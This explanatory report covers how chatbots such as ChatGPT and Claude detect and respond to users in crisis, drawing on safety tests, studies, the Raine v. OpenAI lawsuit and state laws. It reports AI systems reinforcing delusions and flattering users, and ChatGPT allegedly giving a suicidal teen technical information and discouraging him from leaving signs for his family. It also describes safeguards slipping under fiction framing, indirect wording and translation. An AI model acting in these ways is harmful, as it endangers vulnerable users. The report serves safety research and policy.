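The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tested the alerts that OpenAI says it sends to parents in some high-risk situations. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and played four characters in crisis: a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life, a 13-year-old who asked how to cut herself more deeply, and two characters with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour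 and were explicit from the first few exchanges, but none produced an alert.

OpenAI replied that two accounts must have been linked for about three hours before alerts work. Only some of the test accounts met this condition, and the institute does not say how many. This weakens the result but does not overturn it. If only six accounts met the condition, getting no alerts would still make it unlikely that the system catches more than about 40% of such conversations. That calculation assumes the six accounts are independent, which they may not be, since several accounts used the same character.

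Four alerts did arrive during the institute's weeks-long tests. Before OpenAI launched its teen mode in August 2026, an account that received 990 prompts produced two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, an account that received 450 prompts produced two more, each within an hour of the testers raising the subject. The institute concludes that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. But the accounts with a long history had presumably also been linked for longer, so the test cannot fully separate the effect of sensitive conversations from the effect of time since linking. A better test would use an account that had been linked for months and contained only homework, then have the teenager mention suicide for the first time.

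The institute also examined ChatGPT's replies, which are separate from the alerts, and the results show that the same system can miss many real cases and raise many false alarms. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis line, a professional or a medical service. ChatGPT named none of these in 23% of its replies to those prompts before the new teen mode launched and 26% afterwards. The model may also have changed between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not explain the difference. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, where the psychiatrists thought none was necessary.

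Monitors that used simple signals failed in testing. ChatGPT's break reminders appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in single chats with more than 150 messages. They never appeared in three-hour sessions in which testers spread almost 400 prompts over several chats. The system that estimates users' ages never switched an account to the teen version, although testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds and some of the prompts said outright that the user was 13.

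Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* of Claude (2026) found a stronger crisis response. When testers mentioned suicide or showed signs of a serious mental health emergency, Claude offered crisis resources and kept to its position when they pushed back or changed the subject. It also used earlier signs of distress to interpret later questions that looked harmless. But it often stopped doing so when testers opened a new chat. There, even with its memory feature switched on, Claude gave detailed information about harmful substances that it had just refused to give a user with suicidal thoughts. The assessment gives examples but no counts, so it doesn't show how often Claude fails.

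The most precise evidence about a crisis banner comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which tested a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. The researchers described seven patients with suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They submitted each of these 14 descriptions in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and sex.

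The banner, which links to an American crisis line, appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten. One patient was a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared 16 times out of 16 when the description contained only his symptoms, but never when it also contained normal blood test results, even though those results made him no safer.

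The banner also appeared for only one of the six vignettes in which someone was actively considering suicide and had identified a method. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought through how he would do it. Because the banner tended to appear in all variants of a vignette or none, the useful sample size is closer to 14 than to 224. That is too small to estimate a general miss rate, but the drop from 16 out of 16 to zero is hard to explain by chance.

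In the same 32 responses about the 27-year-old, the replying model consistently advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. The model had recognized the danger even when the banner did not appear, so whatever triggers the banner evidently did not use the model's assessment. According to Medical Brief, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. Real users' messages are less tidy than the vignettes, but that could make them either harder or easier to classify.

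### Why laboratory error rates may not carry over

Most researchers test the model through an *API*, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, rather than through the website or app that people use. They do this because it is fast and cheap. The website or app may add a hidden system prompt, filters, or a router that switches between models.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, compared chatbot replies through the API with replies on the ChatGPT website. A language model played a user with conspiratorial, manic or grandiose ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns. Half of the conversations went through the API, and in the other half research assistants copied each message into the website by hand. Two research assistants then scored every reply for harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful ones, such as pushing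 back.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. It also suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour on the website, though the difference was smaller. Researchers therefore cannot correct API results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The API results also changed over time. SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark by Sam Paech, who co-wrote the study, tested GPT-5 through the API in August 2025 and found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, with the same 14 opening prompts and model name, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor. These comparisons rest on only 14 conversations for each model and route, and the scores the two assistants gave individual behaviours had a correlation of just 0.41. Still, the main results were the same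 whether the researchers used either assistant's scores or a language model's.

A larger study by Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, supports the general point. They sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot websites. Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. The largest gap was in a sycophancy test, which presents two versions of a personal conflict with the moral roles reversed and checks whether the chatbot takes the user's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided siding with the user both times 28.4 percentage points more often through the API than on the website. Counting differences in either direction, the average gap across the benchmarks was 6.5 points, and adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system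 prompts to the API requests reduced it only to 6.4.

Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both routes always led to exactly the same model, and they asked single questions in new chats. But whether the gap comes from a filter, a prompt or another version of the model matters little to someone who wants to know how a deployed product behaves.

A monitor's recall measured on API conversations therefore describes its performance on text that users may never see. Precision can change even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same, because it depends on how common real cases are. In the worked example with a false positive rate of 0.1%, halving the number of real cases lowers precision from 53% to 36%. So an unannounced update that makes a chatbot behave better would make each alarm less likely to be correct, and the developer would have to measure the error rates again.

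### Role-play, indirect wording, other languages and voice

A detector can also do much worse on some kinds of conversation than its average error rate suggests. Role-play is the best-documented example. Akpinar and colleagues estimated that 38% of the embedding classifier's flags were correct on Replika chats, which contain a lot of role-play, compared with about 66% on the published excerpts from harmed users' logs. Fiction can also cause misses. In Common Sense Media's tests, Claude wrote a realistic suicide note when a tester said it was for a story.

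The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT's filter for romantic role-play depended heavily on wording. ChatGPT refused when a teenager wrote "I want to kiss you", but when testers asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as though it were the user's partner. The only sign of romance in that question is the relationship it implies.

Signs of illness can be just as indirect. Common Sense Media (2025) found that leading chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions that affect young people. Rein and colleagues write that simple refusal tests miss several kinds of failure, including failures to handle suicidal thoughts that a user only implies.

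Unlike a silent monitor, a chatbot can ask users what they mean. If a user writes that everyone would be better off without her, one direct question may clarify whether she is suicidal. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Claude and GPT-5.5 asked a simulated teenage girl about suicidal intent in their first reply. Models differ widely in this skill, with K-Bench scores for exploring a risk ranging from 22 to 93 out of 100 across 125 model configurations. ChatGPT seems to have gotten worse at this with the launch of its teen mode. The Youth AI Safety Institute found a question in nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to crisis prompts before the launch, but in only 13% afterwards.

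Counting hotline numbers would not reveal this difference, and it can also miss harmful replies. In the test with the simulated girl, Grok gave her crisis lines and, in the same reply, told her she was allowed to wish she could vanish. A checker that looked only for a phone number would have marked that reply as a success.

Evidence from other languages is mostly about general safety filters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which unsafe requests got past a model's safeguards less than 1% of the time in English, but 79% of the time when translated into languages with little training data. Today's models may do much better. Some newer filters cover as many as 119 languages, but much of their training data is machine-translated from English and may not include the ways people in other cultures hint at despair. *EMPATH* (2026), a multilingual test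 of emotional-support chatbots, notes that the largest published benchmark in its field still consists of single exchanges in English.

Voice has received even less attention. Someone may say "I'm fine" in a flat voice after a long pause, and a monitor that reads only the transcript would miss both the tone and the pause. The chatbot's tone could matter too. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) uses 38 scripted conversations to examine whether a model's voice carries signals that the transcript leaves out. Its automated judge still reads only text, while two human listeners rate how warm the voice sounds. The Youth AI Safety Institute did not test ChatGPT's voice mode, so its findings about missed alerts apply only to teenagers who type.

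## What is done when a warning sign is found

A developer can respond to a warning sign with anything from a more careful reply to a call to the police. The mildest responses stay inside the conversation, where the user can ignore them. A false alarm harms the user far more when the response involves other people, as the strongest ones do.

### Responses inside the conversation

The least intrusive measure is to change the chatbot's reply. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do this when a user shows signs of delusion, self-harm or emotional reliance. In one example, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT answers that no aircraft or outside force can do that, suggests calming exercises such as naming five things they can see, and recommends talking to a professional or a trusted friend.

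Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They rated only the replies, so the result does not show that users fared better. The example also includes the line "Let's keep talking", which may comfort a frightened person but prolongs a conversation that could be feeding the delusion. The experiment that fed DelusionScore back to the chatbot tracked what users wrote afterwards, but those users were simulated.

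A *break reminder* usually depends on time rather than content, so it can interrupt a harmful session that no classifier has flagged. But it does little about dependence that grows through dozens of short chats. Parents can set a firmer limit with Quiet Hours, which blocks ChatGPT on a linked teenager's account at chosen times.

A *crisis banner* offers the user outside help. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, Claude's banner links to helplines, which the company ThroughLine selects by location, and to a tool from the nonprofit Koko for writing a personal safety plan. Users can dismiss the banner, and ignoring it does not affect their accounts. The banner can also appear for people seeking help for someone else, according to Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm.

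Anthropic accepts false alarms because it would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone who needs it. But after the banner appears, it does not return for about two hours. If a novelist triggers it while drafting a scene and writes about her own suicidal thoughts an hour later, she may not see it again, though Claude can still suggest help.

The help page says studies consistently show that crisis counselling reduces distress, but names none. Even if that is right, it applies only to people who contact a helpline, and Anthropic does not report how many users do so after seeing the banner. Giving someone a phone number leaves them to make contact themselves. ChatGPT recommended the American crisis line 988 to Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old who hid her suicidal thoughts from everyone else, and NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide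 prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a person trained in assessing suicide risk.

The developer can also switch the conversation to another model, as ChatGPT's router does for messages on sensitive or emotional topics. The evidence that switching helps is indirect. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o when both continued the same real conversations, so a switch between such models should improve the next reply. But the new model still receives the old model's replies, and bad ones can influence what it writes.

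### Responses that involve other people

In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults an alert to someone they know. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
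3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case, and OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message contains no chat details or transcripts.

Human review is a response in itself, and it also filters cases before an alert is sent. The design suits people who want help but may struggle to ask for it during a crisis. It is less suited to someone like Rottenberg, who may never enrol because she hides her thoughts from her family. Users can also remove their contact at any time.

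Parents of teenagers can receive similar alerts if their accounts are linked. OpenAI introduced these alerts in September 2025 and extended them to eating disorders in August 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute's testers received none from newly linked accounts. Alerts that fail may be worse than none if parents rely on them and watch their children less closely.

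Developers rarely end a session because a user is in distress. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, but instructed them not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of self-harm. According to its protocol, people in crisis need to feel heard and less isolated, so Claude should remain supportive while encouraging them to contact other people. Ending the chat could leave a suicidal user alone in a crisis. This argument for continuing is much weaker when the chatbot's own replies are making the person worse.

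The most intrusive response is to contact emergency services. In August 2025, OpenAI told users that it flagged threats to harm others but did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* reports that human reviewers handled cases of possible harm to others. It also describes a gentler plan from the same period, one-click access to emergency services, which leaves the decision with the user. A police visit can save a life, but it can also frighten or endanger someone who was never at risk.

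None of the company documents on these measures reports what happened to users afterwards. OpenAI could ask people who enrol in Trusted Contact for permission to follow up after an alert, and Anthropic could show different versions of its banner to randomly chosen groups and compare how many users open the helpline page. The banner comparison would be easy to run, but users who open the page may not be any safer a month later.

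### How many false alarms each response can tolerate

A simple calculation shows why a banner and a police visit need different detectors. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, B the benefit of responding to a real case, and C the cost of responding to a false one. Responding does more good than harm on average when

p·B > (1 − p)·C, which means p > C / (B + C)

The values in this table are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the required precision rises.

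| Response | Benefit in a real case | Cost of a false alarm | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis banner | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Alert to a trusted contact | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Police visit | 50 | 150 | 75% |

In the earlier example of a service with a million weekly users, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users had a precision of 10%. With these values, that justifies a banner but not the other two responses. A false positive rate of 0.1% raised precision to 53%, which would justify alerting a contact, and a rate of 0.01% raised it to 92%, which would justify a police visit. Nobody knows the actual value of B for any of these responses, because measuring it would require following users after an intervention.

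Human review can make a weak detector usable for stronger responses. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the 1,140 real alarms and wrongly confirm 5% of the 9,985 false ones. They would pass on 1,026 real alarms and about 499 false ones, so precision would rise from 10% to 67%. But they would dismiss 114 real alarms about people who were in danger.

The workload is the larger obstacle. This detector raises 11,125 alarms a week per million users, or about 11 million a week for a service with a billion users. A small team cannot review each one within an hour. OpenAI's reviewers for Trusted Contact have a smaller load because they handle only adults who have enrolled. If many people enrolled, the company would need either more reviewers or a stricter trigger, which would miss more of the people it was meant to protect.

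### Why crisis tools suit dependence and delusion badly

A hotline can help someone who knows they are in trouble. A man who believes he has discovered a new law of physics may feel better than he has in years, so he would have no reason to call one. If a banner appeared while he was drafting a letter to a space agency, he would probably dismiss it as a mistake. Even if he did call, the counsellor would have to question his theory without having read the conversation that produced it.

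Helplines are a poor match for emotional dependence for a different reason. According to Anthropic's help page, people may call a helpline just because they are lonely, so a call could be useful. But helplines provide immediate support, not ongoing therapy, according to the same page. One call will not restore friendships that a user has neglected for months, and the same chatbot is available as soon as the call ends.

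ChatGPT's trusted contacts feature does not cover dependence on the chatbot, because only talk of self-harm triggers an alert. Telling a friend that someone has become dependent on a chatbot might help more than giving that person a hotline number, but it would be far more intrusive when the person is an adult in no immediate danger.

For a delusional spiral, a second opinion from a model without the conversation history may be more useful. Allan Brooks began to doubt his mathematical discovery when he described it to Gemini from scratch, but Gemini endorsed the same theory when reporters had it continue his ChatGPT log. A developer could send only the user's central claim to a fresh model and show the user its assessment, unlike ordinary model switching, which keeps the conversation history. Nobody appears to have tested this as a live response.

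Rules about how a chatbot behaves can also help without any detector. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, OpenAI's rules forbid ChatGPT from talking romantically with users under 18, fostering dependence in them, or suggesting to them that it has feelings. If the model follows these rules, they protect a dependent teenager even when no system has detected the dependence.

### Raine v. OpenAI

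Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their case is the most detailed public account of a monitor that allegedly detected a crisis while the conversations continued.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and uploaded image for signs of self-harm. They say it flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did.

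If these figures are correct, OpenAI did not need a better classifier to notice that something was wrong. Even an alarm that ignored every score below 90% would have been triggered 23 times, and a weekly count would have shown the rise. But the Raines also allege that the moderation system gave a self-harm score of 0% to a photograph of his preparations that Adam uploaded hours before his death. A monitor that judged the image together with the earlier messages would have had much more evidence. The Raines say in their complaint that OpenAI's technology could analyse whole conversations, but they describe only what such an analysis "would have revealed" about Adam's.

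The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of the conversations, although ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text. They attribute this to OpenAI's May 2024 instructions to the model, which allegedly told it never to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed suicide. The replying model had also recognized the danger. In the final exchange the complaint quotes, ChatGPT wrote, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it", but continued to give technical information.

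Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him. According to his parents, ChatGPT urged him not to. An alert to his family would have let someone know, as he said he wanted, but ChatGPT had no parental alerts at the time.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's response that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Both sides' figures could be true, because a model can recommend help 100 times while the monitor records hundreds of warnings and nobody outside the chat learns of either. If the first few dozen referrals did not work, another was unlikely to be enough.

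The parents want the court to order stronger responses as well as award damages. Their requests include having ChatGPT automatically end conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. This would be much narrower than ending every conversation that mentions a user's suicidal thoughts, so Anthropic's objection about abandoning people in crisis would apply only in part.

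The court has grouped *Raine* with similar cases, according to the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were 13 cases at the start of February, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death.

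A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective design even if it was not careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If courts agree, the families could not bring this kind of claim, but they could still claim negligence. Negligence claims could depend heavily on what the company knew, and records of its monitor's warnings might be evidence of that. This could discourage companies from monitoring, unless the law also penalizes them for failing to monitor.

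Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a different case, OpenAI argued in its defence that it could not have known what the man who attacked Florida State University in April 2025 was planning, and that it had no duty to warn.

### Privacy, changes of tone and the right to choose

People tell chatbots things that they would not tell anyone else, so monitoring these conversations is a serious intrusion. Companies reduce it by limiting what they pass on. OpenAI sends no transcripts to trusted contacts, and Anthropic sends no conversations to the helplines or to Koko. But software still scans the messages, and OpenAI's reviewers examine some cases. Monitoring for dependence would intrude more than monitoring for suicide risk, because it needs months of records.

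Monitoring can also lead people to hide the warning signs it is meant to find. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that part of a chatbot's appeal is that it is free, always available and "not judging". A user who expects her parents to be alerted may stop mentioning suicide, use vaguer words or move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. The developer would then see fewer warning signs and might wrongly conclude that its users were doing better. But confiding in a chatbot does not in itself protect a user. Rottenberg's mother believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

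An abrupt change of tone can hurt users too. In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o complained that the service was passing some of their messages to another model without telling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

Turley's answer did not address the main complaint, because users have to suspect a switch before they can ask about it. Someone who has just described a painful memory and gets a noticeably colder reply may think she said something wrong. OpenAI could show a short notice saying that a different model is answering and why. The notice might embarrass some users or help others evade the detector, but paying customers have a reasonable claim to know which model they are using.

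Adults may also prefer a chatbot's company, or want to discuss a strange theory without anyone stepping in. A developer that overrides those choices needs a stronger reason than its own view of a healthy social life. But mania and delusion can impair the judgement a person would use to refuse help.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets users decide in advance who may receive an alert, but it covers only self-harm. In principle, someone with a history of mania could make a similar arrangement for signs of mania. Advance consent works less well for people with no such history, such as Brooks, because they would not know they needed it.

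### What the law requires

American states have begun to require some of these responses, mainly from companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines such chatbots as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. The definition could cover a general-purpose chatbot, since it exempts only narrow uses such as customer service.

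| State law | In force from | Suicide and self-harm | Dependence | Delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Detect and refer to crisis services | No detection duty found | No detection duty found |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Refer users who express it to crisis services | No detection duty | No detection duty |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Detect and respond | Limits on chatbot conduct with minors | No detection duty found |
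| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Detect and respond | Limits on chatbot conduct with minors | No detection duty found |

California requires chatbot operators to refer suicidal users, adults as well as minors, to crisis services. The law does not explicitly order operators to detect these users in the conversation, but they cannot make referrals without doing so. Operators must also remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not mention delusions or emotional dependence.

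New York's law requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer users to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). It also requires regular notices that the user is talking to an AI. Like California's break reminders, these notices might interrupt a harmful session, but they appear whether or not harm has been detected.

Oregon and Washington go further. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains that both states require operators to have a public protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm before offering a companion chatbot. Washington's protocols must also cover eating disorders, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

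Oregon and Washington both address dependence by regulating the chatbot's conduct. In Oregon, a chatbot may not simulate emotional distress when a minor wants to end a conversation. Washington prohibits manipulative techniques such as encouraging minors to keep things from trusted adults. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) names emotional dependency as one of the risks to minors. A company can follow these rules without deciding whether a particular minor is dependent. This avoids the hardest detection problem, but the rules leave adults unprotected.

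Idaho and Nebraska also passed chatbot laws in 2026, as MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports.

From July 2027, operators in California must report every year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state will publish data from those reports. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but they do not have to report missed cases, false alarms or what happened to users afterwards. An operator could report a high number because it finds many people in danger or because it refers many users who are not, such as novelists writing about suicide. To tell the difference, California would also need to require operators to report error rates and do some follow-up with users who agree to it.
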